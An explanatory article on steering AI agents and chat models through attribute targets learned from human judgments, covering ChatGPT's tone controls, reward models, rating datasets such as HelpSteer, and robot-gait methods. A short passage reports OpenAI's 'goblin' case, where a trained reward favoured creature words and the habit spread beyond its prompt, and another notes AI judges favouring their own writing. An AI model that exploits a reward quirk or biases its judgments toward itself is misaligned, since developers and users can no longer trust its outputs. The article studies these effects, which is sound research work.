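# Steering trained agents through attribute targets learned from human judgments

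## What does it mean to steer an agent by attribute targets?

Steering by attribute targets means asking an AI system for more or less of some nameable quality, such as warmth, humour or softness of movement, after its developers have finished training it. ChatGPT users can do this in the app's personalization settings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji on 19 December 2025. Users set each of the four to more, default or less in a menu called Characteristics. Each is an *attribute*, a property of behaviour that people can judge by degree, and the value a user picks for it is a *setting*.

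ChatGPT's menu for adjusting tone likely originated in user protests in 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less chatty GPT-5, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). OpenAI announced a limited trial of similar controls that November, explaining in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that tastes in chat style vary "from person to person and even from conversation to conversation". In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, argued that no single default can suit more than 800 million users, and that many people would rather have a few simple controls than an open-ended text box.

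OpenAI discloses what each setting asks for but almost nothing about how the setting works. Its help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes the styles and gives sample replies to a request for job-interview tips. More warmth should make a reply sound more sincere and kind, while less warmth should make the tone more neutral without making the reply shorter or less complete. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "will try to follow that style". It does not explain there whether choosing More adds a sentence to the model's hidden instructions, draws on training aimed at these four attributes, or does both. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* credits OpenAI with the view that the options "likely" extend the older custom instructions feature. The help page contains no such statement, and OpenAI would have little reason to say "likely" about a menu it built, so this is probably a guess.

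OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) comes closest to describing how such a control works, but it covers a different one, the "Nerdy" personality preset that the company retired in March 2026. Nerdy combined a system prompt (standing text that the developer places ahead of the conversation) with a training reward for nerdy-sounding answers. Characteristics may work the same way, or it may use only text. The menu therefore illustrates the interface well but provides no evidence about the training methods.

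### One reward, one behaviour

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. It assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible action *a* in the agent's current state *s*. For a walking robot, the state might be its joint angles and speeds, and the action a set of motor commands. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of alternating states and actions.

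A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

For many qualities, nobody can write a formula for the reward an agent needs. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, give the example of a standard simulated humanoid whose hand-written reward combines factors such as moving speed and control force. An agent that maximises this reward runs at the specified speed but looks unnatural. People recognise a human-like gait without being able to define it.

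Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by learning the reward from people's choices. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model toward higher scores. A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the penalty usually added in this last step to keep the language model close to a reference model.

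The trouble is that a standard reward model has no input for who is asking. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes the classical assumption as a single hidden reward function that all annotators share. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) has a clean artificial case where that assumption is false. Its 60 simulated raters form three groups of 20. One group prefers answers of 20 to 35 words, another prefers 60 to 90 words, and the remaining group wants technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Take a 30-word answer and a 75-word answer to the same question. A single score must rank one above the other or call it a tie. If it ranks the short answer higher, it contradicts the usual choice of the 20 raters who like detail, and if it ranks the long one higher, it contradicts the 20 who like brevity. Collecting more comparisons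 will not help, because the disagreement is real. (The raters are programs, so the example says nothing about how real people divide.)

Training then moves the policy toward whatever behaviour scores highest on this single score, and every user gets that behaviour. Several behaviours might tie for the top score, but users would still have no way to choose among them.

When rewards are summed, it is mostly the developer who chooses the trade-offs. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) objects to summed rewards because they force this choice before anyone knows what the users will want, and move responsibility for it from the people affected to the system's builder. Summing also loses information. A total of 1.0 might come from a soft, slow walk or a hard, fast one, and an agent that receives only the total cannot tell which. *Scalar reward is not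 enough* (2021) argues that such an agent therefore cannot readily learn several policies for several possible preferences while it pursues one of them.

### Giving the policy a target

One remedy is to infer each person's reward from a handful of their choices, which is the approach of *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. Attribute steering lets the person state the request directly. A *target* is what the user requests for one or more attributes, and a *conditioned policy* takes it as an extra input:

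π(a | s, g)

The expression is the probability of action *a* given state *s* and target *g*. During training, the developers vary *g* and reward the agent for how well it meets each target. Afterwards, the network's parameters stay fixed and the user changes only *g*. The target can be a list of numbers for a robot or text for a language model. Nvidia's SteerLM, for example, puts the requested scores into the model's input text.

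A model given an attribute target as an extra input may still ignore it, or carry habits learned under one target over to another. OpenAI's goblin episode is an example of the second problem. The company applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, that reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy came to account for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. Over the course of training, creature mentions also rose in samples without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion. Users who had never chosen Nerdy therefore got some of its behaviour. This evidence comes from one company's post-mortem of a single verbal habit, though the habit was measured well.

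### Levels, changes and weights

Requests for "more softness" can mean quite different things to the machinery underneath.

A **level** specifies an amount of an attribute, such as "softness 0.7". It requires an *attribute strength*, a number for how strongly the attribute shows in one piece of behaviour, and an *attribute scorer*, a model trained on human judgments to predict that number. The numbers have no natural unit. Guan and colleagues give an example target of −1.5 for softness of movement and 2.0 for step size, but these numbers are meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other clips. Someone who has never watched clips scored 0.5 and 0.9 has little idea what 0.7 will look like.

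A **change** is a request relative to behaviour the user has just seen, such as "softer than that". The user only has to judge an example, without needing a scale, which suits someone who wants a household robot to tread more quietly at night. Guan and colleagues propose a procedure in which the agent shows a trajectory, the user asks for an increase or decrease in a named attribute, and the agent adjusts its reward function and tries again. ChatGPT's menu words its options as changes, but they work more like coarse levels. "More" means more than the default, so a user who has already selected it cannot ask for more again.

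A **weight** sets how much an objective matters, such as making softness count twice as much as speed. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual formula, w · V, where V lists how well a policy does on each objective and w lists the weights. The agent multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and looks for the policy with the highest total. Weights need not be fixed before training. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a method for giving them to an already trained agent in real time.

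Choosing a weight for an attribute is different from choosing a level of it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose softness *s* and speed *v* each run from 0 to 1, and the fastest the robot can walk at softness *s* is 1 − s. If softness counts double, the total at that speed is 2s + (1 − s), or 1 + s. This is highest when *s* is 1, so the best policy has softness 1 and speed 0, which means the robot stands still. The same is true for any weight above 1. With a weight below 1, the best policy is full speed with no softness. At exactly 1, every softness level gives the same total, so no weight singles out a softness of 0.7.

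If the robot had better joints, its best attainable combinations might instead lie on a quarter circle, s² + v² = 1. The same two-to-one weighting would then produce softness 0.89 and speed 0.45. To get softness 0.7, the user would have to weight softness slightly below speed, at about 0.98 to 1, and would need to know the curve's shape to work that out. The level depends as much on what the agent can do as on the weight, and users rarely know what the agent can do.

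The same thing happens in trained agents. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) reports a test of six sets of weights on three penalties, for time taken, accelerating backward and accelerating forward. In the three sets that gave time no weight, the agent learned to do nothing forever, because it was penalized only for accelerating. A user who shifted all the weight from backward to forward acceleration would have seen no difference. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Optimization Via Vector Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the more general point that the policy with the best weighted sum may not be the best on any individual objective.

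One advantage of weights over levels is that they always select something the agent can do. If a user asks for softness 0.9 and speed 0.9, which the robot on the quarter circle cannot achieve together, somebody has to decide which target to relax. A weighting already specifies that tradeoff. Weights may therefore be better for a user who knows what matters but not what is possible, though they are unsuitable for a user who wants a particular gait.

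### Why not just say it in words?

People already steer language models with free text. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT what it should know about the user and how the user prefers it to respond. Free text can express much more than a menu of four settings with three options each. A user can write "Be warm, unless I'm pasting in code," but can't make a menu setting depend on context or adjust a quality the developer left off the list. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* ran into the first limit within a weekend, and wished for different personalities in different chats and for sliders in place of the three options.

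Free-text instructions have no scale and no clean way to change one quality at a time. For example, "Professional", one of the sample personalities that OpenAI publishes for developers, combines instructions for formality, comprehensiveness, clear structure, specialist vocabulary, a cordial but transactional manner, and no remarks about the user's spelling in a single block. Someone who wants only the formality, or half of it, has to rewrite the text and check the result. Instructions can also lose their effect. Simo concedes that ChatGPT sometimes kept using em dashes after a user had forbidden them, and that a personality could drift during a conversation, though she reports that GPT-5.1 follows such instructions more reliably.

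Requesting a specific level makes it possible to measure how far the agent misses. If the user asks for formality 0.7 and the scorer rates the reply 0.55, the *steering error*, the distance between the strength requested and the strength produced, is 0.15. A request for "a bit more formal" can't be checked this way until someone decides how much "a bit" is. A developer can also write a number into the prompt, as in the "formality: 2/7" baseline of *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), but must then test whether the model treats 2 and 3 as different amounts.

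### What the controls have to get right

A small steering error means little if the scorer doesn't measure the attribute as people understand it. The first thing to establish is therefore fidelity, or whether changing a setting does what people meant by it. The requested attribute may change too much or too little (*miscalibration*), or an attribute nobody mentioned may change with it (a *side effect*). OpenAI's wording for reduced warmth, which specifies the same length and completeness, seems meant to prevent one particular side effect, but the wording alone can't establish that it succeeded.

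Users may also request *unseen combinations*, sets of attribute values that never occurred together in training although each occurred separately. For example, a robot's training data may contain soft, slow walks and hard, fast ones, but no soft, fast ones. Asked for a soft, fast walk, the conditioned policy might produce it or fall back on a more familiar walk. The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. ChatGPT's four characteristics allow 81 combinations, and the eight base styles available when the menu launched bring the total to 648. TechRadar's reviewer tried a warm, enthusiastic and cynical ChatGPT and rather liked it, which is encouraging but covers only one of those combinations.

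The remaining question is whether steering by attribute targets helps a person supervise an agent that is already running. Supervisors have to notice that something is wrong, work out which attribute to change, and see the effect before the behaviour does harm. If they can't do this in time, even a control that is accurate and handles every combination of attributes could be no more useful to them than a stop button.

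## How do human judgments become a score for an attribute?

An attribute scorer needs examples that people have already judged. Developers can show a judge two examples and ask which has more of the attribute, or show one example and ask for a rating on a fixed scale. Comparisons put examples in order but don't show how much of the attribute each one has. Ratings do, but people may use the scale differently, so one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4.

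Skipping the judgments doesn't seem to work. Guan and colleagues tried an unsupervised method, which looks for patterns in behaviour clips without human labels. It grouped similar-looking clips but found no meaningful order among them.

### Comparing pairs

The comparison approach comes from computer vision, where most systems before 2011 treated a property such as "smiling" as either present or absent. In *Relative Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) objected that people label in-between cases inconsistently. In one of their photos, Hugh Laurie may or may not be smiling, but everyone can agree that he is smiling less than Scarlett Johansson in another photo and more than Jared Leto in a third. They expected numerical ratings to be inconsistent too, because "With what strength is he smiling?" is harder to agree on than "Is he smiling more than she is?"

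Their method learns a separate ranking function for each attribute. It represents an image as a list of features *x* and scores it as w · x, where *w* is a list of weights. Training searches for weights that score the image judged to show more of the attribute above the other image in the pair by some margin, and that give nearly equal scores to images judged equally strong. This score differs from the confidence of a yes-or-no classifier, which may not order images meaningfully within each group because the classifier only has to separate, for example, smiling faces from unsmiling ones.

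The labels in Parikh and Grauman's experiments were cruder than the argument for them, because they ranked whole categories. In the face dataset, the categories were eight people with 100 photos each, so every photo of Johansson counted as smiling more than every photo of Laurie.

A learned ranking also orders every pair, including pairs where nobody can see a difference. *Just Noticeable Differences* (2015) gives the example of two photos of Barack Obama that may be too close in seriousness to be worth ranking. Similarly, a behaviour scorer will rank a clip with softness 0.71 above one with 0.70 even if no viewer could tell them apart.

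### From choices to strengths

The Bradley–Terry model (1952) is the usual way to turn choices into numbers. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to simulated walking robots, one attribute at a time. Crowd workers watched pairs of clips, each about three seconds long, and answered a separate question for each attribute, such as which robot moved faster, took longer strides or moved more like a human.

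Write z₁ and z₂ for the strengths of one attribute in the two clips. The model assumes that the odds of a judge picking the first clip are e^z₁ to e^z₂. Dividing by the total gives a probability:

P(first) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

Suppose two clips have strengths of 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judges will pick the first clip.

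In practice the strengths are unknown and the choices are known, so training runs the other way. A neural network computes a strength for each clip, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce this loss, summed over all pairs and all attributes:

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

Here *P* is the predicted probability of picking the first clip, and *y* is 1 if the judge picked the first clip, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. When *P* is 0.73, the loss is 0.31 for a vote for the first clip and 1.31 for a vote for the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is *P* − *y*, so each vote for the first clip pushes the gap up with weight 0.27, and each vote for the second pushes it down with weight 0.73. If 73 of 100 judges choose the first clip, these pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

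One network scores every clip, so a judgment about one pair also shifts the scores of similar clips, and the same pair doesn't need 100 votes. Guan and colleagues make a small change to this model by adding the attribute as an input, so a single network can score either softness or step size.

The scale measures how reliably people can tell two clips apart, not how different the clips look. If judges never disagree about which of two robots is faster, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens. The formula sets no limit on that gap, though Guan and colleagues restrict their totals to between −20 and 20 for numerical stability. A small but unmistakable difference can therefore produce a larger gap than a big difference that people disagree about, and a clip scored midway between two others may not look halfway between them.

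### What a setting of 0.7 refers to

The formula depends only on the difference z₁ − z₂, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score moves the two clips to 6.2 and 5.2, but the gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. Both sets of scores fit every judgment equally well, so no number of comparisons can show which set is right.

Dong and colleagues rescale the raw scores to get their 0-to-1 settings. For each attribute, they set the lowest raw score in the dataset to 0 and the highest to 1, and place the rest in proportion. Suppose the raw softness scores run from −1.6 to 2.4. The clip at 1.2 becomes (1.2 + 1.6) / 4, or 0.7. If someone then adds an extremely soft clip with a raw score of 6.4, the range doubles and the same clip becomes 0.35, even though the robot's walk hasn't changed. A setting of 0.7 means "70% of the way from the least soft clip in this dataset to the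 softest", with distance measured by the judges' reliability.

The sample clips in *AlignDiff* show that the middle of a scale can be odd. At torso height 0.5, the two-legged walker moves normally. At humanness 0.5, it relies on one leg as if its right leg were injured, and a more elaborate humanoid robot does much the same. At humanness 0.1, the humanoid falls down and convulses. A user who wanted a "moderately human" walk probably would not have meant a limp, but the dataset contained plenty of bad walking, and limping is better than falling down.

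The scores also depend on the workers' instructions. These define stride as the maximum distance between the feet, but also tell workers to give the weaker mark to a robot that falls, shakes or stands unsteadily, so the "stride" score partly measures balance.

### Why one frame is not enough

Guan and colleagues distinguish attributes visible at one moment, such as step size, from those that extend over several steps, such as softness of movement. Their scorer assigns a number to each state in a clip separately and adds the numbers up. This can still capture some qualities of movement because a robot's state can include speeds as well as positions, so a hard landing stands out even in a single state.

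Adding up the scores of individual states loses the order of events. Two clips that contain the same states in a different sequence get identical totals, although one might show a steady rhythm and the other a stumble. Guan and colleagues had to deal with this when they scored the instability of a robot arm, because a trembling arm may pass through ordinary positions and only their sequence reveals the tremble. They joined five consecutive states into one, which lets the scorer detect short irregularities but not slow ones.

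Dong and colleagues instead use a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to read the whole clip and return one strength per attribute. They criticise the earlier work for reducing attributes to single steps. This criticism is fair for the step-by-step reward that Guan and colleagues later train, but less so for their scorer, which sums over the entire clip.

### Rating on a scale

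For language models, Nvidia collected ratings on a large scale in its HelpSteer project. (Zhilin Wang is the first author of all the project's papers discussed here.) *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes 37,120 responses that about 200 people in the United States rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how much expertise it would take to write the response) and verbosity (how much detail it includes). Written guidelines define each level of each attribute, and raters had to pass a test on 35 sample responses before starting.

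People rated each response independently of the others, partly because this takes less work than comparing every pair. Four responses to a prompt need four sets of ratings but form six pairs, and ten responses need ten sets but form 45 pairs.

A scorer for ratings is simpler than the Bradley–Terry version. The network takes the prompt and response and outputs five numbers, and training reduces the squared difference between each number and the corresponding human rating. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these ratings have a fixed zero, so adding 1 to every output of an accurate scorer would make every prediction off by a point.

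The difference matters more for language than for robot clips, because people normally compare two answers to the same prompt. A Bradley–Terry scorer can therefore add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is then not necessarily better than a response scoring 2 on another. One way to put the scores on a common scale is to compare answers across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that scorers trained on such comparisons outperformed those trained on same-prompt comparisons, on HelpSteer and one other dataset. Part of the benefit seems to have come from greater variety between the compared answers, since the technique helped significantly where the two answers to a prompt were very similar.

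Ratings lose fine detail. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), people rated two responses on five-level scales and then said which was better. When the two had equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so five levels were too few to record a difference that people could see.

### How far the raters agreed

The first HelpSteer had one rater per response, which makes it impossible to tell a careless rating from an unusual opinion. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 responses, two for each prompt, and at least three people from a pool of about 1,000 rated each response. The same person rated both responses to a prompt in sequence, which allowed some comparison and was intended to make the ratings more consistent.

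The following table gives the agreement between raters as weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements to the process | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
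| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The right-hand column overstates how much raters agreed. Nvidia clarified its guidelines, which is a real improvement, but it also removed raters who often disagreed with the others, kept only the three closest ratings of up to five, and dropped about 10% of samples because raters were too far apart on helpfulness. About half of all the ratings collected were excluded from the dataset. The remaining ratings were selected in ways that ensure high agreement, so the first column is probably a better guide to how far two ordinary readers would agree.

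Raters agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness, which is surprising because helpfulness sounds much vaguer. The filtering targeted helpfulness, but the gap existed before it. One partial explanation is that kappa tends to be low when most ratings are similar, and verbosity ratings varied less than helpfulness ratings. The same effect would also apply to coherence, since nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average of 3.64 out of 4. Still, some users will probably find the levels of a verbosity control wrong.

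Raters agreed only slightly more when they compared responses. Before filtering, kappa for the preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was 0.489, compared with 0.465 for the first helpfulness ratings. This is an imperfect test of Parikh and Grauman's claim, because the raters also had to say how much better the preferred response was, and "better" is a broader question than "smiling more".

The five attributes also may not all be distinct. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so a scorer has few examples from which to learn the difference. Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06, so verbosity is a much better candidate for a separate control.

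### What replaced the ratings

Nvidia's later collections dropped the five-attribute scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Coding tasks went to people with software engineering experience, science tasks to people with relevant degrees, and tasks in 13 languages other than English to fluent speakers. Raters compared two responses on a six-point scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and gave a short reason.

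This is richer data for training a generally good assistant, but a developer can't tell from a single preference how verbose either response was. Steering work therefore still uses the old ratings. *ORBIT* (2026) uses HelpSteer as a test, where the goal is to raise helpfulness and coherence while lowering verbosity.

For a companion dataset, people wrote a paragraph of feedback on each response. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) converted these paragraphs into attributes. An AI model, DeepSeek V3, extracted yes-or-no statements from each paragraph, such as "code readability: no", along with the words that supported them. The team kept a statement only if all the other raters of the same response had made a similar point. This reduced 1.2 million statements to about 100,000, covering 1,414 distinct qualities instead of five.

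They chose yes-or-no labels because people have different ideas of what separates a 3 from a 4, and because "very concise" is hard to tell from "concise". They also discarded the 13.8% of statements that the AI had marked "partially". For steering, this discards what a user wants to adjust, which is the degree of the attribute. A scorer trained on yes-or-no labels can still output a probability of "yes", but Parikh and Grauman's warning applies, because being sure that a response is concise is different from finding it extremely concise.

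### Strict raters and real disagreement

Training on many people's ratings evens out some of their differences. Suppose two raters have the same opinions, but one always gives a point less. If they give a response 3 and 2, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 2.5. The scorer's input doesn't identify the rater, so it learns to predict the average rater's score. This is useful, and SteerLM got better results from a scorer's predicted labels than from the raw human ones. Comparisons avoid the problem, since a strict and a lenient rater with the same opinions pick the same response.

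The same averaging also erases disagreements that are not mistakes. If half the raters give a joke 0 for humour and half give it 4, the scorer learns to predict 2, exactly as it would for a joke that everyone found mildly funny. When raters compare two items instead, an even split gives both items the same strength, as if nobody could tell them apart. Majority voting loses even more information because it discards the minority's judgments completely. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) criticises majority voting for treating subjective questions as though they had one true answer.

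*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those that Nvidia had filtered out. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs, not counting ties and cases where everyone's preference was slight. The team read a sample of these pairs to find the causes, which could overlap. Verbosity contributed to the disagreement in 44% of the sampled pairs, formatting in 32%, and outright errors in a response in only 24%.

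The scores from scorers trained in the standard way mostly didn't reflect this disagreement. A scorer trained on combined helpfulness ratings put the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on which was better. The average gap was 0.86 for pairs they agreed were tied and 1.22 for disputed pairs. It rose to 1.34 where raters strongly preferred opposite responses, even though those pairs give the least reason for a confident prediction.

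Disagreement between people should affect attribute scores less than general preference scores. Two people who disagree about whether a long answer is better may well agree that it is longer, and each can then set verbosity to suit themselves. The finding that verbosity causes so many disputes is therefore an argument for giving users a verbosity control. The argument is weaker for humour, because people disagree about how funny an answer is.

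Zhang and colleagues propose scorers that predict a spread of opinions for each response instead of a single number. These scorers were better at telling pairs of responses that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, raising AUROC by 0.16 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A steering system could use such a scorer to warn users that people disagree about what a given level of an attribute looks like.

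### AI judges in place of people

Paying thousands of people is expensive, so in 2023 developers began using AI models as judges instead. Two widely used datasets from that year, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4. Wang and colleagues used human raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* because GPT-4 picked the better response only 86.0% of the time on a standard test, well behind the best scorers trained on human judgments, and favoured its own writing. They also barred the raters from using language models. AI judges are now far more capable than GPT-4 was, so the 86% figure is mainly of historical interest.

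The order in which a judge sees two responses can matter too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people chose the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, possibly only because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges in 2023. Developers can check for this bias by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time.

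More capable AI judges will not necessarily handle disagreement better, because there is no correct winner when people want different things. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner even where people were divided, and gave models lower scores for reasonable choices such as asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

Language models are more promising when asked narrow questions. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) gives a language model the definition of one attribute and a few scored examples, then has it score the candidate responses side by side. Scoring them together gives each response a rating while letting the model compare it with the others. The system then picks the response whose scores are closest to the user's target. A developer can add an attribute by writing a definition and a few scored examples.

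*RLBFF* gives the AI a smaller role, since people still do the judging and the model only sorts their comments. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted statements against the original feedback, and the majority agreed with the AI on 88.9% of them. The volunteers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.447), so the feedback itself may have been unclear in some of the remaining 11%.

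## How do robots and game agents learn to meet a target?

An attribute scorer only rates behaviour, so turning a request such as "softness 0.7" into motor commands takes another stage of training. Guan and colleagues learn a reward that is highest for behaviour close to the target. Dong and colleagues built AlignDiff, which plans movements to match a target as the robot moves. A 2026 method rescores an agent's stored experience under other rewards. All this work took place in simulators, where a walking robot and a game character pose much the same problem.

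### A reward for getting close

Guan and colleagues' method RBA-Global (RBA stands for relative behavioral attributes) trains a second network that takes the target as an extra input and gives the agent a reward at every step. The simplest reward would be given once, at the end of a clip, and would be higher the closer the clip's scores were to the target. Guan and colleagues avoid this because such a reward is usually hard to optimise. An agent that receives a single number after 100 steps gets no information about which steps made the walk too hard.

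Training this reward network needs no further human judgments. A program draws three clips at random from the dataset, and the scorer gives each clip a list of strengths, one per attribute. One clip's list serves as the target. The program then compares the other two clips by their distance from it:

d = √[(softness − target softness)² + (step size − target step size)²]

Suppose the target is softness 1.0 and step size 2.0. A clip with softness 0.5 and step size 2.0 is 0.5 away from the target, and a clip with softness 1.0 and step size 0.8 is 1.2 away. The program labels the first clip as preferred because it is closer. Training then adjusts the network until the preferred clip's rewards add up to more than the other's, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that trained the scorer. If the two distances are almost equal, the program labels neither clip as preferred. The network learns what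 to reward for many different targets from thousands of these triples, each made up of a target and two clips.

The distance formula counts a one-point miss in softness the same as a one-point miss in step size, although the two scales have no common unit. An attribute with more widely spread scores therefore has more influence on which clip wins, whether or not users care about it more.

Users set the level of an attribute by asking for more or less of it, without having to type in a number. The system starts with the lowest and highest strengths in the dataset and shows the behaviour for the midpoint. If the user asks for more of the attribute, the system discards the lower half of the range and shows the new midpoint. With softness scores from −4 to 4, for example, it would start at 0, move to 2 after "softer", and then to 1 after "less soft". Three answers narrow the range to an eighth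 of its original width.

This search is fast, but one wrong answer discards the half that contains the right value, and the basic procedure has no way to recover it. Real users comparing two similar walks will sometimes answer wrongly.

### Editing the last clip

RBA-Global needs a fixed list of attributes because the target has one number for each. Guan and colleagues also propose RBA-Local, which doesn't use attribute strengths. Its reward network takes as input the clip the user just saw, one attribute, and a direction of change. The network should give the highest reward to a clip with a small but noticeable change in that attribute and little or no change in anything else.

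The training examples are pairs of clips, such as a walk and a slightly softer version of it. The network learns to prefer the softer version to clips drawn at random from the dataset. Most random clips differ from the original too much, too little, or in the wrong attribute, so they serve as negative examples.

RBA-Local can in principle handle any number of attributes, but it moves in small steps, so a user who wants a very different walk has to ask repeatedly. The developer also has to find pairs of clips that differ slightly in one attribute and hardly at all in the others, and people may disagree about how small a noticeable change is. RBA-Global can use any varied collection of clips.

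Both methods can identify an attribute by its position in a list or by a sentence embedding, a sequence of numbers that represents the meaning of a phrase. Embeddings might someday let a user name an attribute that wasn't included in training, since "gentle" and "soft" have similar embeddings. Guan and colleagues used them only to label known attributes, and neither type of label was consistently better.

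### How many rounds a simulated user needed

Guan and colleagues tested nine attributes in four simulated tasks:

- a two-legged walker, with step size and softness of movement
- a robot arm lifting objects, with speed and instability
- a car changing lanes, with sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind
- a snake, with width of bend, compression of the body and speed

In these tests, a program gave the feedback instead of people, and the clips came from hard-coded motions or from agents trained with elaborate hand-written rewards. The program calculated softness from the walker's speed and how fast its feet landed. This is a sensible way to test the system, but the case for learning attributes from people is strongest where nobody can write such a formula. The results show that the system can find a physical quantity when the feedback is perfectly consistent, but they provide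 no evidence that people would call the resulting walk soft.

For each task, the team chose 20 target behaviours that were not in the dataset. An attempt succeeded if, within 500 rounds of feedback, the agent came close enough to the target on every attribute, with a tolerance of roughly a tenth to a fifth of the attribute's range. The baseline was ordinary preference learning, in which the simulated user only picks the better of two clips. The table gives the success rate and the average number of rounds in successful attempts.

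| Task | RBA-Global | RBA-Local | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 95%, 4.0 rounds | 70%, 7.1 rounds | 100%, 162.3 rounds |
| Robot arm | 100%, 2.8 rounds | 70%, 12.2 rounds | 60%, 159.5 rounds |
| Snake | 85%, 4.2 rounds | 55%, 6.5 rounds | 5%, no average given |
| Walker | 100%, 3.8 rounds | 95%, 5.5 rounds | 100%, 84.6 rounds |

Repeated halving should take about three or four rounds at this tolerance, so RBA-Global's reward seems to have responded properly to most targets. Preference learning reached every target for the car and the walker, so the advantage there was in saving the user effort, not in what the agent could do.

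The comparison slightly favors the new methods because a round of attribute feedback can include a direction for each attribute, while a preference is a single choice. The counts also leave out the initial labelling of about 200 ordered clips to learn two attributes with RBA-Global, or about 200 before-and-after pairs with RBA-Local. But developers do that labelling once for all users, and the gap between 4 rounds and 85 or 162 is far too big for the extra information about direction to explain.

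Precise targets were harder to meet. With a tolerance five to ten times tighter, success rates varied by task from 55% to 80% for RBA-Global, 25% to 45% for RBA-Local, and 5% to 35% for preference learning. RBA-Local was unlikely to do well because the test required changes smaller than any in its training pairs.

Both methods also failed more often near the ends of an attribute's range. In one attempt, RBA-Global raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps did not get longer and the search was stuck. RBA-Local sometimes showed the same clip again when the simulated user asked for more softness from a walker that was already taking very large steps.

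Guan and colleagues blame the reward network for RBA-Global's failures. Their plots show that the scorer's output still rose with the physical measurements at the extremes. This makes sense because the scorer learns only one order per attribute, while the reward network has to learn a different order for every possible target. The way the system chose runs may also have contributed. Dong and colleagues, citing the project's code page, explain that it repeatedly ran the scripts and policies that had produced the dataset and picked the run with the highest reward, rather than training a new policy for each target. If few of those runs were extreme, there would have been few good matches for extreme targets, even with a perfect reward.

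### A planner that takes the target as input

Picking from old policies works in a small simulation, but a household robot would need a policy for every kind of walk anyone might want. Otherwise, Guan and colleagues' approach requires training or adjusting a policy whenever the user changes the target. To avoid both, Dong and colleagues designed a planner that takes the target as an input, so the user can change it while the robot is moving.

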